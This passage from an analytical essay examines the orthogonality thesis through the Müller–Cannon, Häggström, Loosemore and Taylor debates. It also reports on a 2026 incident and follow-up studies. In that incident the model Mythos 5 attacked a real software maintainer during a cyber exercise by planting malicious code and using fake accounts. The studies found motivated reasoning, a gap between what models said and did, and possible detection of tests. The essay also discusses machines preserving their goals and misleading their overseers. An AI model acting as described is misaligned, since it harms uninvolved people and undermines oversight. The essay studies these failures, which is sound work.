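Four pilot studies, each with 331 to 374 participants, also found that people expected more intelligent AI to be more moral. In study 2b, the breakthrough raised trust in the AI by about two points but made no clear difference to trust in Tom. The results for danger were inconsistent. In study 3, participants expected the smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

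People can reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to understand moral norms better. The rise in motivation is more surprising, because those studies defined intelligence only as success at reaching goals. People can hardly expect a system of very low intelligence to care about fairness, so part of the rise may reflect a belief that a mind needs some understanding to have moral motives at all. Participants also knew little else about OmegaAI and may have assumed that its makers had tried to make it safe. Myers and Everett doubt this explanation because the studies described the breakthrough purely as an increase in intelligence.

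The orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and morality to go together in practice, so the ratings don't show that people reject it. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they credit this mainly to developers' work on safety training. If they are right, people who trust a model because it is clever will be wrong about any clever model that didn't get that training.

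## Müller and Cannon's Go player and two meanings of intelligence

People often use "intelligence" for more than the skill at achieving goals that Bostrom meant by it. In the everyday sense, an intelligent person can also think well about what to aim for. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing AI relies on both senses without noticing the difference. They reconstruct the case as two premises and a conclusion:

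- Premise 1: There is a realistic chance that someone will build a superintelligent AI, and people would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: An AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goals.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

Müller and Cannon call premise 1 the singularity claim, and premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. The singularity claim requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to a given goal.

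An argument that changes the meaning of a word halfway through is invalid, even if all its premises are true. For example, any running speed can go with any diet, so if "fitness" means only running speed, any level of fitness can go with any diet. This is false if "fitness" also includes eating well. Similarly, if general intelligence includes judging goals, a claim that is true of instrumental intelligence may be false of general intelligence.

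Müller and Cannon therefore try using one meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes hard to believe. People can examine their goals on ethical grounds and change them, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless. A machine that thinks far better than people should be able to do the same. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, they doubt it is enough to make a machine an existential risk. The program AlphaGo already plays the board game Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because its calculations cover only the game.

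### The Go player's thoughts

To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts that it might have. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses five of them in his reply:

1. If I bribe my human opponent I can win, so I will rob a bank to get the money.
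2. I can't win if someone turns me off.
3. Killing all humans would improve my chances of winning, so I should do it.
4. Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility.
5. Other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

According to Müller and Cannon, people who warn about AI assume that the machine can have thoughts 1 to 3 but not thoughts 4 and 5. They write that this line "seems to be arbitrary". A machine that realises a bank robbery could help it win a board game can evidently work out what is relevant far outside the game, so they ask why it would never realise that reflecting on its goal might be relevant too.

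Müller and Cannon use an army to illustrate the ability to take a wider view. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win so that both enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence, and see no reason why a machine with this ability could not reflect on its goals.

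These examples don't show that taking a wider view leads anyone to give up a final goal. The general abandons the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult presumably cared about the child's happiness before the game began. Both drop an instrumental goal for something they already cared about more. The Go player does the same when it stops looking for good moves and plans a bribe.

AlphaGo is also a poor test of whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous, because its skill is narrow. Instrumental intelligence can be broad, and Müller and Cannon themselves quote a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A single language model can now discuss Go, bribery and the ethics of promising in one conversation, so a machine is clearly capable of thoughts 4 and 5.

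### Four explanations of why a machine might keep its goal

Müller and Cannon give four possible explanations for why a superintelligent machine would keep pursuing a foolish goal. They reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström judges each explanation separately.

| Possible explanation | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot reflect on its goals | Wrong, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that people can |
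| It can reflect on them but doesn't | Uncertain; it would sometimes reflect, and how often may depend on its design |
| It reflects but never revises them | Nearly right; it would revise its final goal rarely or never, except in special situations |
| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

His case rests mainly on the claim that the machine would hardly ever revise its final goal, because it would have to judge any proposed change by the goal it still had. Dung later made the same point against Müller and Cannon. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and its paperclips unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips for it. The maximiser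 rewrites its goal because that will result in the most paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

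This reply makes his position hard to test. If a machine gave up its goal after reflection, he could always say that the goal had not been final. It is then an open question whether the machines people build will have final goals in his sense. Häggström isn't sure that even people have them. He suggests that we change our aims so readily because we are confused about what we want, not because we are more intelligent than a single-minded machine. The closest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so they are a poor example of someone who knows exactly what he wants.

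### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström's answer to the charge of arbitrariness is more successful. He calls a thought "weakly accessible" to a machine if the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and "strongly accessible" if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, including all five thoughts about Go. But greater intelligence can make a conclusion harder to reach. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

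Whether the Go player would accept thought 4, that killing all humans has negative utility, therefore depends on what "negative utility" means.

| Meaning of "negative utility" | Would the machine accept thought 4? | Would accepting it change the machine's plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer Go games won | No, because "other things being equal" means that the number of wins stays the same | It doesn't accept it |
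| Less pleasure, minus suffering, in the world | Yes, if it is true | No, because the machine cares only about Go |
| Objectively bad | Only if there are objective moral truths and the machine can discover them | Only if discovering them would move it to act |

Müller discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong under the name VCM. He explained that a related item on the list, about overall utility, referred to pleasure and pain. He added that readers only had to agree that such thoughts were worth considering, and that on his and Cannon's interpretation the orthogonality thesis rules out considering them. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals a machine can have, and it doesn't limit what the machine can think about. A Go player could consider all fourteen thoughts, agree with many of them, and still act only on those that help it win.

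Häggström goes further and claims that all intelligence is instrumental. He can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal, so he concludes that "intelligence" can have the instrumental meaning in both premises. The machine's superhuman grasp of ethics would then be another tool for winning at Go, for example by helping it predict what people will do.

He is right that the premises can share a meaning, so the argument isn't invalid for the reason Müller and Cannon give. Broad skill at achieving goals could be enough to put a machine beyond human control, and Bostrom's thesis is about that same skill. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) similarly reads Bostrom as requiring a superintelligence only to match or exceed what human intelligence can achieve, whatever abilities it uses.

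But an ability that helps someone achieve a goal can also change that goal. Learning to read may help someone get a promotion, and what she reads may make her want a different career. Häggström hasn't shown that a machine could become good at achieving goals in every kind of environment without its own goals changing in a similar way.

### What Häggström concedes about moral realism

In the fourth part of his paper, Häggström considers a possibility, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", that would defeat most of his argument. The Tall Order combines moral realism with the claims that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover the moral truths and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. If all this is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably abandon its goal. Häggström also admits that his reply to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed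 that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible, which the Tall Order would call into question.

Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. He argues that uncertainty about it lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Let p be the probability that the Tall Order is true, and r the probability of catastrophe if it is false. If a machine that followed the true morality would be safe, the overall probability of catastrophe is

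$$(1-p)\,r$$

With made-up values of 0.3 for p and 0.2 for r, the result is 0.14. Häggström himself estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

A machine that followed the true morality might not be safe for people, though. Häggström recalls that Bostrom supposes, in one example, that only pleasure has value. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from ideal for this, so it would kill us all. Müller and Cannon also think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it.

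Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon write as though moral realism were true, without saying so. Müller said on LessWrong that they had tried not to assume it. He asked whether a machine's reflections would resemble human moral thinking, but didn't answer the question. In another comment he wrote that one might say they assumed the results of such reflection "are not random". He also admitted that they had no theory of goals, and so couldn't say whether an agent must keep some goal fixed to judge its other goals. This leaves a large gap in their case, because a machine's reflections could follow a consistent pattern and still lead it to a goal that is terrible for people.

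Häggström credits Armstrong with pointing out a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order: a reflective machine could settle on any of a limited number of goals. Its designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposes. They would need to find out which of these goals are good for people and start the machine close enough to one of those.

### Whether judging goals is part of intelligence

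The dispute would look different if everyone defined intelligence more broadly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has the "instrumentality thesis". They suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with this ability could form its own view of the tasks people gave it, and decide whether and how to resist them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that any definition of intelligence reflects values, and they don't claim to have discovered what it really is. They argue that this broader definition raises the question of whether people want completely obedient machines or ones that help decide what is worth doing.

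*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes the same two abilities but uses "intelligence" only for pursuing a goal efficiently. It calls the control of that process "wisdom", though it says the boundary between them isn't sharp. By this definition, a paperclip maximiser could be highly intelligent but unwise, whereas by the broader one it would lack an important part of intelligence. The machine would be equally dangerous either way, so this part of the dispute is about how to define the word "intelligence".

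The definition of intelligence people use can still affect which machines they build. If developers measure progress only by how well a system completes its tasks, they have little reason to work on its ability to question those tasks. But that ability would not necessarily make a machine safer, because a machine that can refuse to help with a crime might also refuse to let its owners correct it.

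The rest of the dispute is about what machines will do. Müller restated the argument on LessWrong as the claim that if a superintelligence could both be out of human control and have any goals, there is an existential risk. That version is valid, so the question is whether one machine could have both properties. Müller thinks that the breadth needed to escape human control would also lead a machine to reflect on its goals. Neither he nor Häggström offers evidence from actual machines about whether such reflection would change their goals. Müller and Cannon do accept that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

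Cannon returned to the subject in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* but did not address Häggström's reply. He argues that the usual conception of intelligence covers solving a problem but not working out which problem matters. A machine that is intelligent only in this sense might "solve" climate change by getting rid of people. Cannon draws on enactivism, a theory that a living thing's need to keep itself alive determines what is relevant to it. For example, a cell has to distinguish nutrients from waste. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* likewise appeals to the needs of living things when it calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic".

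Cannon's theory weakens the argument of his earlier paper with Müller. If what matters to a being depends on what kind of being it is, a Go program could reflect on its goal forever and human suffering might still never matter to it. Cannon therefore proposes making AI as similar to people as possible, with a body and a precarious existence of its own. He concedes that this wouldn't guarantee shared values, since people are very much alike and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence.

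## Loosemore's nanny and the machine that knows it is mistaken

Cannon's story of a machine that "solves" climate change by getting rid of people is one of a family of stories in which a machine carries out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Critics often answer that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to make such a mistake. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore turned this answer into an argument about logic, arguing that the stories are believable only to people who picture an AI as a logic engine that cannot doubt its own conclusions.

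### The galaxy of smiling faces

Yudkowsky told one of the earliest of these stories in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, who had written about superintelligent machines in 2001. In the story, engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then build an AI that tries to get the highest possible score from this network. While the AI is weak, it makes people smile. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it gets a far higher score by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

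Hibbard objected in 2006 that the story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore quotes the exchange at length and finds Hibbard's reaction quite reasonable.

A version with two inputs, "the mouth curves up" and "the face belongs to a living person", shows how the network could go wrong. All the training pictures show living people, so training settles only two of the four rows in the truth table, giving 1 for a smile on a living person and 0 for a frown. Four of the 16 possible tables fit these two rows. One is AND, which the engineers want. Another copies the first input, so it gives 1 for any upturned mouth, including a drawn one. The method that trained the umbrella unit would raise all four tables equally, so it could not separate AND from the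 rest. Preferring the simplest circuit would favour the copy over AND, because copying an input takes no gate.

In 2011 Yudkowsky made the general point that even a million training pictures don't ensure that the simplest boundary around the smiling ones will exclude every smiley face an AI could build. If it did, he added, the AI would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces instead.

An AI built this way can have an accurate model of what a smiley face is. One part predicts outcomes and another scores them, as in the program that ran the clinic and the workshop, and better predictions don't retrain the scoring part. Hibbard's objection therefore fails against this design. It is stronger against an AI that scores outcomes with its own growing understanding of happiness, since that understanding would distinguish people from drawings.

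### The nanny's plan

Loosemore took his nanny example from a 2012 article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. In a similar story from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, a machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of anyone who seriously suggested this, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it suggests the same thing.

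Loosemore thinks programmers could stop the nanny with a simple precaution, adding "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had already called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would rewire anybody before asking permission. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he argues that Yudkowsky must be assuming that efficiency overrides everything else, when designers could easily give it a low priority.

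The two men have different instructions in mind. Suppose that correcting the code would raise the programmers' satisfaction to 80 out of 100, and rewiring their brains would raise it to 100. A machine told to maximize satisfaction will choose the rewiring, even if it doesn't care about efficiency. A machine told to do nothing without permission would have to ask before rewiring anyone. Loosemore is right that the second instruction would block the plan, but only if the machine asks honestly. A machine with a strong goal of getting a "yes" could describe its plan misleadingly, so the designers would have to rule that out too.

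### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore says these stories are popular because their authors imagine only one kind of AI, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. He contrasts it with another kind, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence.

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols with clear meanings, joined into statements about the world | Small active units that may mean nothing individually |
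| Thinking | Rules derive new statements from old ones | Units adjust together to satisfy many weak constraints |
| Goals | Explicit goal statements and a utility function | Spread through the system and sensitive to context |
| Examples with human-level ability in 2014 | None | About seven billion people |

A weak constraint is one that the system will break if enough others outweigh it. People use weak constraints when they read. A smudged letter halfway between H and A looks like an H in "T?E" and like an A in "C?T", because readers use the neighbouring letters to help identify it. In a nanny of this kind, "make people happy" would be one constraint among thousands. The drip would satisfy it but break many others, such as the one against doing things to people who are begging you to stop.

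Loosemore's seven billion human examples show that a mind can be intelligent without running on formal logic. They are poor evidence that such a mind will be kind, since people have often forced things on one another, sometimes sincerely believing it was for the victim's good.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore grants that a logical AI could hold uncertain beliefs and attach probabilities to them. But he objects to the assumption that once it reaches a conclusion, nothing can make it consider whether its reasoning has gone wrong. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

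A superintelligence would have many reasons to doubt itself. It would know that many of its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries and that new information can overturn its beliefs. Its probabilities would contain errors. Updates to its reasoning engine could have unexpected effects, and limited resources would force it to cut searches short, which would sometimes change the answer. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny all this and adding that the drip is a perfect example of such an error. He says the story works only if the nanny answers "I don't care".

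He considers that answer incoherent because the nanny knows it makes mistakes but behaves as though it couldn't. A superintelligence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm system, putting the checking code in the most secure place possible. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become the nanny, though the summary of the longer version says only that the redesign would "(probably)" make it safer. If he were right, strong orthogonality would be false for the nanny's goal, since only a defective machine could have that goal.

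But never reviewing a conclusion is a habit, and a habit can't contradict a belief the way another belief can. An author may believe every sentence in her book and still expect one of them to be wrong. The nanny would contradict itself if it believed both that it makes mistakes and that its conclusions are always true, but the stories don't require the second belief. Loosemore's main evidence that they do is a "Golem Genie" described by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), which recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. A genie could follow its rules exactly and still be very unsure about the facts.

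### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Rob Bensinger gave the standard reply in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a year before Loosemore's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant, and they worry that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". They reject the story of an AI that carries out its task without ever realising that people wanted something else. They regard that story as another case of mechanomorphism, because it treats the AI like a runaway lawn mower.

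On this view, "I don't care" is a perfectly coherent answer. Whether it also deals with Loosemore's point about self-doubt depends on the nanny's goal. Suppose the goal is to give people whatever the programmers meant by happiness, and the nanny is 90% sure that they meant the drip. It values getting this right at 100, getting it wrong at −500 and doing nothing at 0. The drip's expected value is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so the nanny starts preparing the needles. Then the programmers protest. If they would protest 5% of the time when the drip was what they meant, and 99% of the time when it wasn't, the probability that they meant the drip falls to

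$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

The expected value is now about −310, so the nanny gives up the plan. Loosemore is right about this machine. It accounts for the possibility that it misreads people, so a protest changes its decision without it needing to redesign itself.

Now suppose the goal is to have as much dopamine as possible in human brains. The nanny learns from the protest that the programmers wanted something else, but this doesn't change how much dopamine it expects from the drip. This machine can doubt itself in every way that Loosemore lists. It might test the drug on a few people first, in case it wears off or shortens their lives, and this self-doubt would make it better at carrying out the plan.

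Loosemore still has a point against one design. The goal of his logical AI is a statement in the same language as its beliefs, such as "maximise human happiness", and the machine has to work out what "happiness" refers to. It could get this wrong, as it could anything else, and "it knows but doesn't care" is an awkward description of a machine that is still deciding what its goal means. But the machine needs some standard for deciding, which could be the programmers' intentions or a fixed test of brain chemistry. Logical consistency doesn't favour either, so the designers would have to make the machine defer to what they meant.

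The prediction about redesign has the same weakness. A nanny that wanted dopamine might well adopt a more flexible way of thinking if this improved its plans, but it would have no reason to change its goal too, as Häggström and Dung argued about the paperclip maximiser.

### What happened when the machines were networks

Today's most capable AI systems are not the kind of logic engine that Loosemore criticised. Like his swarm design, a language model has no list of goal statements, is made of units that rarely have clear meanings individually, and is very sensitive to context. The resemblance is far from complete, because a language model passes its calculations through its layers in a fixed order, whereas Loosemore's units would keep adjusting to one another. He also wrote that neural networks had so far served only as parts of systems and that nobody had built a whole mind on swarm principles.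 Language models are therefore an imperfect test of his proposal, but a reasonable test of the idea that the danger comes from rigid logic.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). AISI had deliberately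 left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

During the exercise, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas". To find out whether an honest mistake explained the attack, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the real internet. The replay started when the model was about to submit the code and was working from a summary of what it had done so far. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

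With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. It still attacked, or prepared to, just as often as before, and with all 16 additions it did so in every run.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This prohibition is the study's closest parallel to the programmers' objection to the drip in Loosemore's scene. Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three failures concerning, though they note that developers would normally put such a limit in the instructions rather than in a summary.

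The results only partly fit the description of a machine that knows and doesn't care. While working on the task, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, so the knowledge it showed when questioned may not have affected what it did. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in a sum that it had apparently done another way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

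### Doubt in one direction

The researchers also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model compared. In about 90% of its answers, it cited as evidence a file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12% of answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake.

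All these arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training may have favoured models whose beliefs shift towards whatever helps them finish a task. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers describe their evidence about training as relatively indirect, and much of the study relies on what the models wrote about their own thinking.

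Loosemore predicted nearly the opposite failure, in which a machine reaches a conclusion and can't reconsider it. Mythos 5 could doubt whether the maintainer was real, and it often resolved those doubts in favour of the attack. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and the possibility never came up in the rest. A network's sensitivity to context can lead it to excuses as readily as to objections, so it doesn't make the network safe in the way Loosemore expected.

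### Newer models and the limits of the replay

The replay starts just before the attack, so it shows whether a model will stop but not how often it would start an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore ran a larger test with 100 simulated exercises, each opening with a record of failed attempts. Models sometimes targeted outsiders in these exercises too.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in other runs for not doing so |
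|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged that the attack was wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so GPT-5.5 might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher than the measured one.

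Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement may therefore come from better behaviour or better detection of tests, and the study can't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real person.

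The newer models' results were less reassuring in the replay of the July incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap just in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All these results come from cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers offer no evidence about how far the findings apply to other work.

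Anthropic ran its own simulation of a separate incident involving Mythos 5, and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5. Each time they took one, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know how they would treat real people. In July, however, Mythos 5 had said that a real maintainer was simulated.

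## A paperclip maximiser that learns more, and whether its goal survives

Mythos 5's task seems to have influenced what it believed about the maintainer. The orthogonality thesis depends more on whether beliefs influence goals. A paperclip maximiser has to learn a great deal to become superintelligent, and something it learns might change its goal. Suppose it starts in a workshop, able to rewrite its own program, and goes on to learn about itself, other machines and physics.

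### Reasons to keep a goal and reasons to change it

Early on, the machine might discover that it could have a different goal. Bostrom gives it a reason to refuse the change, which is that it will make more paperclips in future if it still wants to make them. Häggström and Dung later used the same reason.

Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little if someone deletes one copy, as long as the others have the same goal. People tend to put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals.

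He also lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goal:

- Others may treat it better if they can see that it has a different goal. A machine might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let its trading partners check that it has.
- Others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- Its present goal may be about its own goals, as when someone wants to become a person moved by compassion.
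- Part of the goal may cost more to store than it is worth. If the maximiser's utility function includes a long clause about paperclips near black holes, which it will almost certainly never need, it can delete the clause and use the memory for something else.

In each case the machine changes its goal because the change serves the old one, so it hasn't decided that paperclips are pointless. People can also choose to change their goals. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake later.

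A machine that has a reason to protect its goal may still fail to do so. It can make mistakes when it rewrites its own program, and if it is a trained network, its goal may not be in any one place where it could be protected.

### The maximiser meets other machines

Häggström's ultimatum is an example of the second situation. A stronger machine gets the maximiser to adopt a new goal by promising it $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser can't pretend to agree, because the stronger machine can read its program.

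In a footnote, Häggström says that the result depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. It accepts the ultimatum whether it compares what each choice would cause or what each choice would be evidence for. But it would apparently refuse under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to resist blackmail. This approach evaluates a whole way of deciding, including its effect on others who can predict it, and people have little reason to issue an ultimatum to a machine they know will refuse.

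*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) works out several more cases, including one about a promise to a person called Alice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice can supply enough wire for 100 paperclips and wants the maximiser to promise her 20 of them in return. Once the wire has arrived, the maximiser will have 80 paperclips if it keeps its promise and 100 if it breaks it. Alice foresees this and supplies nothing. Now suppose the machine visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as losing 50 paperclips. Breaking the promise then scores 50 and keeping it scores 80, so Alice can trust the machine, and it ends up with 80 paperclips instead of none.

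Changing its goal makes sense for the machine if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, cares how others treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. The last condition is hard for neural networks to meet, because even their makers find them hard to interpret.

In the oddest case, the maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, and the extra paperclips serve its original goal.

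A series of sensible changes can also defeat the original goal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the average of their two goals to make the alliance binding. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave ten million of each item, while agreement would leave 30 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under the averaged goal, war scores ten million and agreement scores 15 million, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has approved both changes and now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by including a condition in its first change that any later change must also be good for paperclips. Miller and colleagues admit that this precaution would rule out some of the gradual drift they describe elsewhere.

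They expect the outcome to depend on the competition:

| The machine's situation | What happens to its original goal |
|---|---|
| It is far more powerful than anyone else | It keeps the goal |
| A few others are powerful enough to matter | It changes the goal somewhat, in ways that depend on its intelligence |
| Many equals compete, and falling slightly behind is fatal | It gives up almost all of the goal for one that helps it influence the others |

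The last row is for the case where all the machines have the same technology and fail to agree on limits. Even then, they might not all end up alike. If aggressive machines do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two could last.

Miller and colleagues say that these cases refute "strong" orthogonality, the claim that almost any intelligence and goal are compatible in any environment. Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim, about how hard it is for an agent with a given goal to exist, and the cases don't refute it. They do undermine the assumption that a machine will keep its original goal. Nothing in the process favours people, because a goal that helps a machine win allies may also help it blackmail its enemies.

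### Taylor's position between independence and convergence

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks goals can change in a less calculated way. Her 2024 essay on what she calls the obliqueness thesis takes a position between the orthogonal view, that a mind's goals need not change as it becomes more intelligent, and the "diagonal" view, that all minds converge on the same goals. She thinks increasing intelligence tends to change goals without making them all converge. Her rough guess is that the true relationship lies about three degrees from the diagonal, and one of her readers guessed 60, but she says it is unclear what such a number would measure.

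She rejects the diagonal view mainly because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and because people who claim complete convergence ought to give an argument for it. Her main target is strong orthogonality, which she interprets as a claim about the length of computer programs:

$$\text{agent} \approx \text{intelligence} + \text{goal} + \text{a constant}$$

If this is right, a programmer could write the intelligence once and then give it any goal just by describing the goal. Taylor doubts that a mind's intelligence and goals can be separated so neatly.

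Taylor's argument starts from the limits on what a real mind can compute. In the standard theory of rational choice, an ideal reasoner has initial probabilities and a utility function. Evidence changes the probabilities, but the utility function never has to change. This reasoner also sees every logical consequence of its beliefs immediately, which no physical machine can do. Taylor therefore prefers a model called logical induction, which she helped to develop. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves these probabilities as it computes for longer.

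If a statement has a proof, every logical inductor's probability for it approaches 1. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecidable, meaning the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. Two logical inductors that start differently can settle on different probabilities for such a statement, so more thinking does not always bring their beliefs together.

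Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips if a certain mathematical statement is true and thumbtacks if it is false. It initially assigns the statement a probability of 0.3, so it makes thumbtacks. If it finds a proof, it will switch to paperclips, as any machine with this goal would. If the statement is undecidable, one such machine might settle on 0.3 and another on 0.7, and they would make different things forever. Miller and colleagues point out that a machine with such a goal needn't rewrite its utility function when it learns the answer. But the switch would look like a change of goal to an observer.

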